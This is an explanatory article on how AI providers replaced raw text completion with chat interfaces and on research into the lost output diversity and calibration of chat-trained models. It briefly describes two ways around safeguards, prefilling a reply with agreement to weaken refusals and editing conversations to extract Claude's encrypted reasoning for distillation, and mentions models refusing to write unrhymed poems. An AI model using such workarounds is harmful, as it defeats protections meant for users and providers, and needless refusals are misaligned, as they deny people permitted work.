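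According to the guide, the Messages API offers better error messages and request checks, and customers need it to send images or use the Claude 3 models, Anthropic's most powerful at the time. As at OpenAI, developers who wanted the newest models had to accept the new format. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, cites Anthropic's warning about future models in its plan for the change, *Migrate to Anthropic Messages API*.

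It isn't clear whether Anthropic's old text completion endpoint still works with any model. In October 2026, Anthropic's technical reference, *Create a Text Completion*, still described how to use it. According to that page, future models won't be compatible, yet it lists Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models as options. Its sample request uses Claude 2.1, which Anthropic retired on 21 July 2025, according to the company's *Release Notes*. If the newer models still require the Messages API, the old endpoint has no models left to run, and the list of options may have been copied from elsewhere in the documentation.

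Anthropic has also removed other parts of the older way of working. In August 2026, its *Claude Platform release notes* announced that a new version of its Python software package would no longer support text completion. In October, a new version of the API dropped the settings for temperature and nucleus sampling. Branwen had put much effort into learning to set these same controls in GPT-3's Playground. According to Anthropic's *API versions*, a request containing either one now returns an error on every model. Developers who stay on the previous version of the API can still adjust them for older models.

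### Writing the start of Claude's reply

Prefill let developers use a limited form of text completion within a chat. The developer wrote the first words of the assistant's turn, and the model continued from them as though it had written them itself.

In an example in Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favorite color. The developer writes the start of the answer, which says that an AI assistant doesn't have one, but that if it had to pick, "it would be green because". Claude has to supply the reason. Branwen had done much the same with his parodies.

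Prefill was especially useful when a program had to read the answer. Many programs exchange data in JSON, a format in which an object begins with an opening brace. If the developer prefilled the brace, Claude would usually continue with the data and skip any introduction. In a role-play game, a developer could prefill a character's name in brackets to help keep Claude in character. Anthropic told developers that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" Claude's performance.

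With Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, Anthropic stopped letting developers end a conversation with an unfinished assistant message for Claude to continue. A user in a *Discourse AI* forum thread had a chatbot that worked well with Claude 4.5 but, after the change to 4.6, returned an error saying that the conversation "must end with a user message". Developers can still include assistant messages earlier in the conversation, for instance to show Claude an example answer.

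The official reason, in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, is that Claude has become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most uses of prefill no longer need it. Anthropic suggests a different replacement for each use:

| What developers used prefill for | Anthropic's suggestion |
| --- | --- |
| Getting JSON or a label from a fixed list | Ask for the format, or use structured outputs |
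| Skipping a friendly introduction | Tell Claude to answer directly |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | Write a clear request |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | Quote the end of the answer in a user message and ask Claude to go on |
| Reminding Claude of something in a long conversation | Put the reminder in a user message |

For data formats, structured outputs are probably better than prefill. Prefilling a brace settles only the first character, and the model can still make a mistake later. Structured outputs restrict the whole answer to a format the developer specifies. If an email must be labeled a complaint, a question or praise, the software can rule out any token that doesn't lead to one of those labels. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* says the feature guarantees answers in the right format. Anthropic took the feature out of beta a week before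 releasing Opus 4.6, so developers had a supported alternative by the time they lost prefill.

Asking for a continuation is a less exact substitute for prefill. If a story stops mid-sentence, prefill makes Claude continue from the next word. If the developer instead quotes the unfinished sentence in a user message, Claude has to decide where to resume and may repeat part of the sentence or add a comment.

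Prefilling a reply with an agreement to help makes the model much less likely to refuse, whether the request is harmful or harmless. Removing prefill therefore makes the assistant harder to manipulate. Anthropic may have welcomed this effect, but the reason it gives for the removal is about the models' abilities, and its advice mentions only unnecessary refusals.

Earlier models still accept prefill, but they are gradually being retired. Anthropic planned to retire one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 November 2026.

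### Checks on edited conversations

Developers can also influence a chat model by editing earlier messages in the conversation. Their program usually sends the whole conversation with each request, so it can shorten an old message or replace one of the assistant's answers with text the assistant never wrote. This is often useful, for example when a program has to summarize the early part of a long conversation to save tokens.

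In September 2026, Anthropic began to limit such changes in conversations that include Claude's reasoning. The API gives the developer an encrypted copy of this reasoning, called a thinking block, which the developer sends back with later messages so that Claude can use it again. The API now returns an error if the messages, instructions or tools that came before the block have changed since Claude produced it.

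Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check is meant to prevent distillation, which here means using Claude's outputs to train another company's model without permission. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic says that people have done this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that models trained on the results may gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The check also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in protecting its models from competitors.

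The restriction first applied to new accounts using Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic extended it to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Developers can still edit a conversation if they let the API remove the affected reasoning, though Claude may then need more tokens to redo it. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to keep conversations "append-only", adding new messages without changing old ones. GPT-3's Playground, by contrast, let users rewrite any part of the text before asking for more.

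### From messages to longer tasks

In March 2025, OpenAI released the Responses API, an interface for models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. It returns a list of items, which can include messages, reasoning and requests to use tools, whereas the chat endpoint mainly returns the assistant's next message.

Suppose someone asks whether to move tomorrow's picnic indoors. With the chat endpoint, the developer's program would have to look up the weather and send the result in a second request. With the Responses API, the model can use a web search that runs on OpenAI's servers and answer in a single request. OpenAI can also store the conversation, so the developer doesn't have to resend it each time.

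OpenAI closed its older Assistants API in August 2026 and directed users to the Responses API. By November, its list of replacement models specified the Responses API for the "pro" reasoning mode of its newer models. Chat endpoint users may therefore face the same kind of pressure to switch that completion users faced in 2023. But OpenAI hadn't announced any plan to close the chat endpoint by then, and the Responses API keeps the endpoint's developer, user and assistant roles.

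### Completion in code editors

Programmers still use text completion every day, often without thinking of it as a language model like GPT-3. As they type in a code editor, a suggestion appears in gray at the cursor, and they press a key to accept it. Chat would suit this poorly because writing a request could take longer than writing the missing line.

GPT-3 could only continue from the end of a text, while programmers often work in the middle of a file. In this example, a line is missing where the cursor stands:

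```
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    # cursor here
    return round(mean, 2)
```

A model given only the text before the cursor might well write "return total / len(numbers)". That is a sensible way to finish the function, but here it would make the last line useless. A model also given the last line will probably write "mean = total / len(numbers)", because that line needs "mean" to be defined.

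Bavarian and colleagues at OpenAI described a simple way to train models for this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022). A program cuts a document at two random points, which gives it a beginning, a middle and an end. It then moves the middle to the back and adds special tokens to mark the three pieces. For our function, the rearranged text would be:

| Position in the training text | Piece of the function |
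| --- | --- |
| First | The two lines before the cursor |
| Second | The line after the cursor |
| Third | The missing line |

The model trains on this text by predicting the next token as usual. By the time it reaches the missing line, it has already seen the code on both sides. The editor later sends the first two pieces in the same order, and the model writes the third. Bavarian and colleagues found that models could learn to do this from half of their training documents without getting worse at ordinary left-to-right completion.

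GitHub Copilot, a widely used programming assistant, has both a chat window and suggestions at the cursor. GitHub trained a special model for the suggestions in 2025 and reported that general chat models tended to repeat code from before the cursor or overwrite code after it. Mistral, a French AI company, launched its programming model Codestral in 2024 with a separate fill-in-the-middle endpoint, which accepts the text before and after a gap. These models may have had further training on good suggestions, so they aren't necessarily base models, but they still complete a document rather than speak as an assistant.

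### Base models that people can download

Anyone who wants a model to continue raw text, as people did in 2020, can still download an open-weight base model, which is one whose parameters the developer has published. People can run it on their own computers or rent a machine that is large enough. The developer can stop supporting the model but can't switch off copies that people already have. OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters, so its customers couldn't keep copies of their own.

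Several companies continued to release base models after chat became dominant. In 2025, they included DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, Google with its Gemma 3 models, and Mistral. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organization in Seattle, published base versions of its OLMo models with the training data. Arcee AI, an American startup, released a base model called Trinity Large in January 2026.

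Other developers withhold some or all of their base models. In 2025, Alibaba released base versions of the smaller Qwen3 models but only assistant versions of the largest. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models the same year without base versions. Anthropic has never offered the public a base version of Claude. The strongest commercial models are therefore available only as assistants, and people who want a base model have to choose among open ones.

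These newer base models also differ from GPT-3 in their training text. Some developers include instructions and answers in the original training text, particularly towards the end, when they tend to use their best material. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says that the Qwen2 base models were trained on instruction data for many kinds of task. A model trained this way may answer a bare question much more reliably than GPT-3 did, even before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

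Arcee evidently thought the difference mattered to some users. Alongside the finished base model, it published an earlier version called TrueBase, which it had trained on 10 trillion tokens without instruction data. Leaving out that data removes one source of assistant-like behavior. Chatbot writing on the web is harder to avoid, because people have posted a great deal of it since 2022 and it ends up in the pages that developers collect for training. The small base models in Maczan's tests also sometimes produced an assistant's disclaimers. Some may have come from instruction data and others from ordinary web pages, but the test couldn't separate the two sources.

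## What was given up with base models

Some developers publish a base model together with the chat models made from it, so researchers can give them all the same task and see what the extra training changed. The chat models are usually far more useful, but their answers vary less, their probabilities are less accurate, and their writing tends to sound alike. Other losses are unrelated to training, such as when a company withholds a model's token probabilities or shuts down a model that researchers still need.

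### Twenty-five jokes

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. Of these, 909 were repeats of the same 25 jokes, all of which already existed.

This is an example of mode collapse, in which a model gives most of its probability to a few typical answers. (In statistics, the mode is the most common value.) Training a model against a reward can cause it even when people barely prefer one answer to another. InstructGPT's training increased the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If we leave aside the extra term for ordinary text, that training would eventually settle on these probabilities:

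π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, β is the weight of the penalty, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose two jokes about coffee start out equally likely and the first scores 0.1 higher. According to the reward model, people would choose the first joke only 52.5% of the time. But InstructGPT's β was 0.02, and exp(0.1/0.02) is about 148, so the fully trained model would produce the first joke about 148 times as often as the second. Actual training may stop long before that point, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

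Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters add to the problem because people tend to like familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to give higher marks for helpfulness to the answer that a base model considered more likely. If α is the strength of this bias, then among equally good answers the formula becomes

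π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

With a β of 0.02 and a hypothetical α of 0.06, γ is 4. Three equally good jokes would change like this:

| Joke | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 11% |
| C | 20% | 2% |

With the training, the chance that two people who ask for a joke get the same one rises from 38% to 76%. Setting the temperature to 0.25 would have the same effect on these three jokes. Users can't undo the training just by raising the temperature, because high temperatures also tend to make the text incoherent.

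### Collapse without reinforcement learning

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described text-davinci-002 as much more confident in its answers than the base model davinci. The post also discussed a model that researchers had trained with rewards for positive text, whose stories drifted towards wedding parties however they began.

janus originally blamed RLHF in the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, then learned that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way. In a correction at the top of the post, janus asks readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentions RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* announced the correction separately so that people would hear about it. The model had learned only by imitating good answers, so janus's observations were now evidence that imitation alone could make a model repetitive.

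Another post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, and some cases where RLHF models' outputs varied more than those of base models. A commenter on the post had the opposite impression, that text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was more collapsed than text-davinci-002. Comparing these two models gives only weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because they may have differed in other ways.

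### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Researchers can now follow the change stage by stage in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the model, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories. They had each version write 16 answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

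Two of the finished models, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different training data. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The second stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, so the figures may not add up exactly because of rounding:

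| Stage | Think | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimization | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate answers from only two AI models, which probably wrote in similar ways. Instruct started from Think after this training, but regained some of the lost variety when it learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who value variety not to copy the answers of just one or two models.

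They also tested six models trained with reinforcement learning straight after the base stage, without imitation or preference pairs. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. So reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a collapse in variety, though most of these models were rewarded for correct mathematics, working code or following a format rather than for pleasing a human rater.

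Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so losing it was not a drawback. On one programming test, correct answers had become only slightly more alike, which accounted for less than 10% of the overall loss. On a test of following exact instructions, greater similarity among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss.

The conflict between quality and variety was sharpest in fiction. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about seven distinct ones, while the finished models' stories amounted to about two and a half. But an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. A reader who wants one decent story is better off with the chat model, even though its stories are more alike.

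### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares models on tasks chosen because predictability is a disadvantage. It tests the base version of Llama 3.1 against Meta's chat version and three versions made with part or all of Tulu 3, an open training method. Each version was tested at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

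When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the chat models answered 7 far too often, and Meta's version did so most of the time. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, but only by a little, so training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias, which people also have.

When next asked for ten numbers in a row, the chat models used the numbers more evenly, but they tended not to repeat any, which is another human habit. The most common number of repeats was zero for every chat model, compared with three for both the base model and truly random sequences.

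In the games, the models played against a program that could read their probabilities and always chose the best reply to their most likely move. If a model gave "rock" 90%, the program played paper. In hide and seek, it looked in the model's most likely hiding place. These are the results for the larger models, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
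| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, imitation only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The test shows how badly a predictable model could lose to an opponent who can see its probabilities, but ordinary opponents can't see them. Any programming language can generate random numbers, so that problem is easy to fix. It's harder to fix when a model has to be unpredictable as part of a larger task, such as bargaining for someone.

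For the poetry test, West and Potts asked for four-line poems on everyday subjects and had people compare them in pairs. They held four contests, one per subject, with five poems from each of three models. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest, including one about coffee that begins with adenosine and caffeine, but it never wrote the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality, so training on those preferences would tend to make the poems nicer and less surprising. Four contests are too few to draw conclusions about poetry in general.

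### Do different models give the same answers?

Asking several chat models may not add much variety, because their answers may also resemble each other. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They turned the answers into embeddings and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of the sets of 50 answers from one model to one request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

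Jiang and colleagues also asked the models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers didn't establish why the models' answers were so alike, but suggested that the cause might be the original training text, later training, or text written by other models.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that a similarity of 0.8 isn't as high as it looks. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score much higher even if their ideas are different. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared only such answers, for example one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief, the typical similarity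 was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't dispute that the models often compared time to a river. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers did so, but many rarer ideas also appeared. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody had asked a matching group of people for their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to do this on a small scale, but they suspected that language models had written most of their paid participants' answers.

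### Calibration

A base model's training encourages it to give probabilities that match the frequencies in its training text. If "yes" follows a certain kind of question 80% of the time, the model gets the lowest loss by giving "yes" a probability of 80%. But if the model is trained to maximize reward, and "yes" is rewarded 80% of the time and "no" the other 20%, it gets the most reward by always saying "yes".

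OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 measured how closely the probabilities the model gave its answers matched its accuracy, before and after it was trained as a chat assistant. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers dozens of academic subjects, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points before the training and 7.4 points afterwards.

Later studies found related problems with numbers. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compared base and chat models on questions with several valid numerical answers and found that the chat models gave too much probability to a few of them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could choose options in set proportions. One model chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target proportion.

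The researchers tried telling the model about its record and showing it 20 examples in the right proportions. They also told it to draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick the option whose range contained that number. This would work if the draw were fair, but the model has to make up the number, so its bias can return at that step.

Someone who reads only the answer may not mind any of this. If the model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, a good assistant should say "probably" every time, instead of "yes" to four people and "no" to the fifth. The loss matters more for programs that use the probabilities, such as an email sorter that has to spot doubtful cases.

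### Other voices and simulated people

Gwern Branwen could get an essay in his own style from GPT-3 just by typing a line announcing it. A chat model can imitate an author too, but the user has to ask, and the result may drift back to the assistant's usual style. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, says that the outputs "start to sound the same" and that some models have refused to write poems that don't rhyme.

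Zhang and colleagues asked a chat model for a short story beginning with the words "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman named Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is looking for an explanation.

Users can ask a chat model for a different voice. This can change how it writes, but there is less evidence that it increases the number of distinct ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by telling 15 chat models that they were poets known for startling images. For all the models together, one measure of how widely the wording and content of the answers spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the equivalent number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

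Variety is especially important when researchers use a model to simulate people. Suppose 55% of the public supports a new law. A simulation of 100 people should have about 55 supporters, but a model that has collapsed to the most common answer may produce 100. Researchers could still identify the majority view from that simulation, but they couldn't use it to study disagreement.

Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's answers to prompts on contested subjects varied 78% less than the base model's, one of its largest losses of variety on any task. Its answers still sometimes contradicted each other, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different opinions or confusion. The models weren't playing particular people, so this is indirect evidence about simulated surveys. Naous and colleagues offer more direct evidence, since their simulated chat users worked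 better when built from a base model than from a chat model.

Zhang and colleagues had chat models play people being asked to donate to a children's charity, and compared the simulated donations with those in 200 real conversations. The pattern of donations was closer to the real one when they asked the model for several possible replies with probabilities at each turn and then picked one than when they asked for a single reply. With the first method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model specially trained on such conversations. The simulated people also resisted more and sometimes changed their minds. The test didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show whether base models or chat models simulate donors better.

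### Branching and token probabilities

Text completion also gave users more control over how they explored a text. Loom, a writing tool that janus developed, shows a story as a tree. The user generates several continuations from any point, follows one and can return later to try another. Five continuations at each of four successive points produce 625 possible stories.

A chat window can offer a second attempt at an answer, but to explore a text as a tree of continuations, the user also has to be able to stop in the middle of a sentence, change a word and have the model continue from there. Prefill, which lets the user write the start of the model's reply, made this possible within a chat until Anthropic began to withdraw it. The continuations also have to differ, because if all five continuations of a story begin with the character Elara leaving, the tree has only one useful branch.

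At first, developers who moved to OpenAI's chat endpoint also lost access to token probabilities. West and Potts needed these for the opponent in their games, and had them because they ran open models themselves. A chat model's probabilities wouldn't fully replace a base model's, because they show how likely the assistant is to write a word, while a base model's show how likely the word is in the kind of document it is continuing.

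### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Researchers who used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API depended on the company to keep the model running. OpenAI has since shut down the old models, and running the same prompts on a replacement would test a different model. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat Reynolds and McDonell's translation tests or Lu and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments on the order of examples in a prompt.

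The argument about whether text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003 was more collapsed has the same problem, because researchers can now study only the outputs that people saved. janus's mistake also shows how hard it was to draw conclusions about the models when OpenAI hadn't clearly explained how it trained them.

Saved outputs can still be valuable, although they can't show how a model would have responded to a new prompt. Jiang and colleagues privately shared the answers of 43 models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who counted the metaphors again and found a river in 90.2% of them. A weaver, supposedly the second main idea, appeared in only 3.3%.

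Closing any hosted model causes this difficulty, whether it completes text or chats. In one way, researchers are better off than they were in 2020, because the Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3 at every stage of its training. OpenAI never gave outsiders anything like that for GPT-3. But Karouzos and colleagues' results come from models with 7 billion parameters, and much larger commercial models may behave differently.

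### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a method that needs no training or access to token probabilities. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. They reason that a model that favors typical responses will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but a request for a range of jokes with a varied set.

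On their automatic measure, the method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. They also had people rate how different two texts were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

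For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the improvement, so asking for probabilities may add little there. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) supports that suspicion. It tested models on simple questions with many correct answers and counted how many of these they found. With a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o found 92.8% when asked for all the answers and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

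The benefits extend beyond creative writing. Zhang and colleagues had chat models write 1,000 mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on them. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three tests. Training on questions generated one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. Repetition is also a problem in reinforcement learning, because a model that keeps making the same attempt gives developers little new to reward. *PRISM* (2026) addresses this by training models to produce different correct solutions on demand.

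Asking for five answers takes more time and can reduce their quality, particularly with smaller models. Users also have to know to ask. Jiang and colleagues would rather have developers preserve variety during training, so users don't have to do anything. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a provider could add suitable instructions to the system prompt without involving the user.

### Variety and reliability

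Most people used GPT-3 for ordinary tasks rather than to explore a tree of stories, and they needed the first answer to be good. Chat training can help a lot with this. In Karouzos and colleagues' results for school mathematics, the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of the problems on the first attempt, and Olmo 3 Think solved 93%.

Still, when the base model had 16 attempts at each problem, it solved at least 94% of them at least once. Choosing its most common answer raised its score by 24 points, to about 80%. The same procedure raised Think's score by only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly all the same. A user could make the base model more reliable by running it 16 times, but would pay for 16 answers and still do worse than with one from Think.

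Agreement among answers is less helpful when the model is wrong. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's score. A person who asks a collapsed model the same question five times may get the same misconception five times and take the repetition as confirmation.

### Removed or only hidden?

If two versions of a model get the same prompt and respond differently, the cause must be the training. If one model responds differently to two prompts, then whatever the second prompt brings out was still in the model. Zhang and colleagues made both kinds of comparison with poems from Tulu 3, which starts from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

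| Version | How they asked | Diversity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Reference level | 45.4% |
| After imitating example answers | One poem at a time | 20.8% |
| After preference training as well | One poem at a time | 10.8% |
| After preference training as well | Several poems with probabilities | About 30% |

Training lowered the model's variety score by almost 35 points when it was asked for one poem at a time. Asking for five poems in one reply recovered more than half of that loss, so the model could still write a wider range of poems than it normally did. But the earlier poems in a reply can influence the later ones and make repetition less likely, so this isn't quite the variety of a base model that starts afresh each time.

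Zhang and colleagues' test with American state names deals with that objection better. When they asked for one state at a time, the answers were mostly a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a list with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. The model still had the frequency information, even though it hardly affected which state the model named.

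The chat template causes part of the difference. *The Price of Format* kept the model the same and replaced the template's special tokens with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". Zhang and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both cite it as evidence that templates reduce variety.

Karouzos and colleagues also changed the format by inserting an empty block where Think normally writes its reasoning, so that it answered immediately. Its accuracy fell, by 32% on the hardest mathematics, but on nearly every task its answers were no more varied. They concluded that the loss of variety was in the model's parameters and that changing the prompt alone could not fix it. That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports, because they didn't ask the model for several answers at once. The Tulu results suggest that a better request can recover a good deal of the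 variety, though not all of it.

Outsiders can compare different prompts on commercial models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, but they can't compare these models with their base versions, because the companies don't offer them. If one prompt works, the model had the ability already, but if every prompt fails, outsiders can't tell whether training removed the ability or they haven't found the right prompt.
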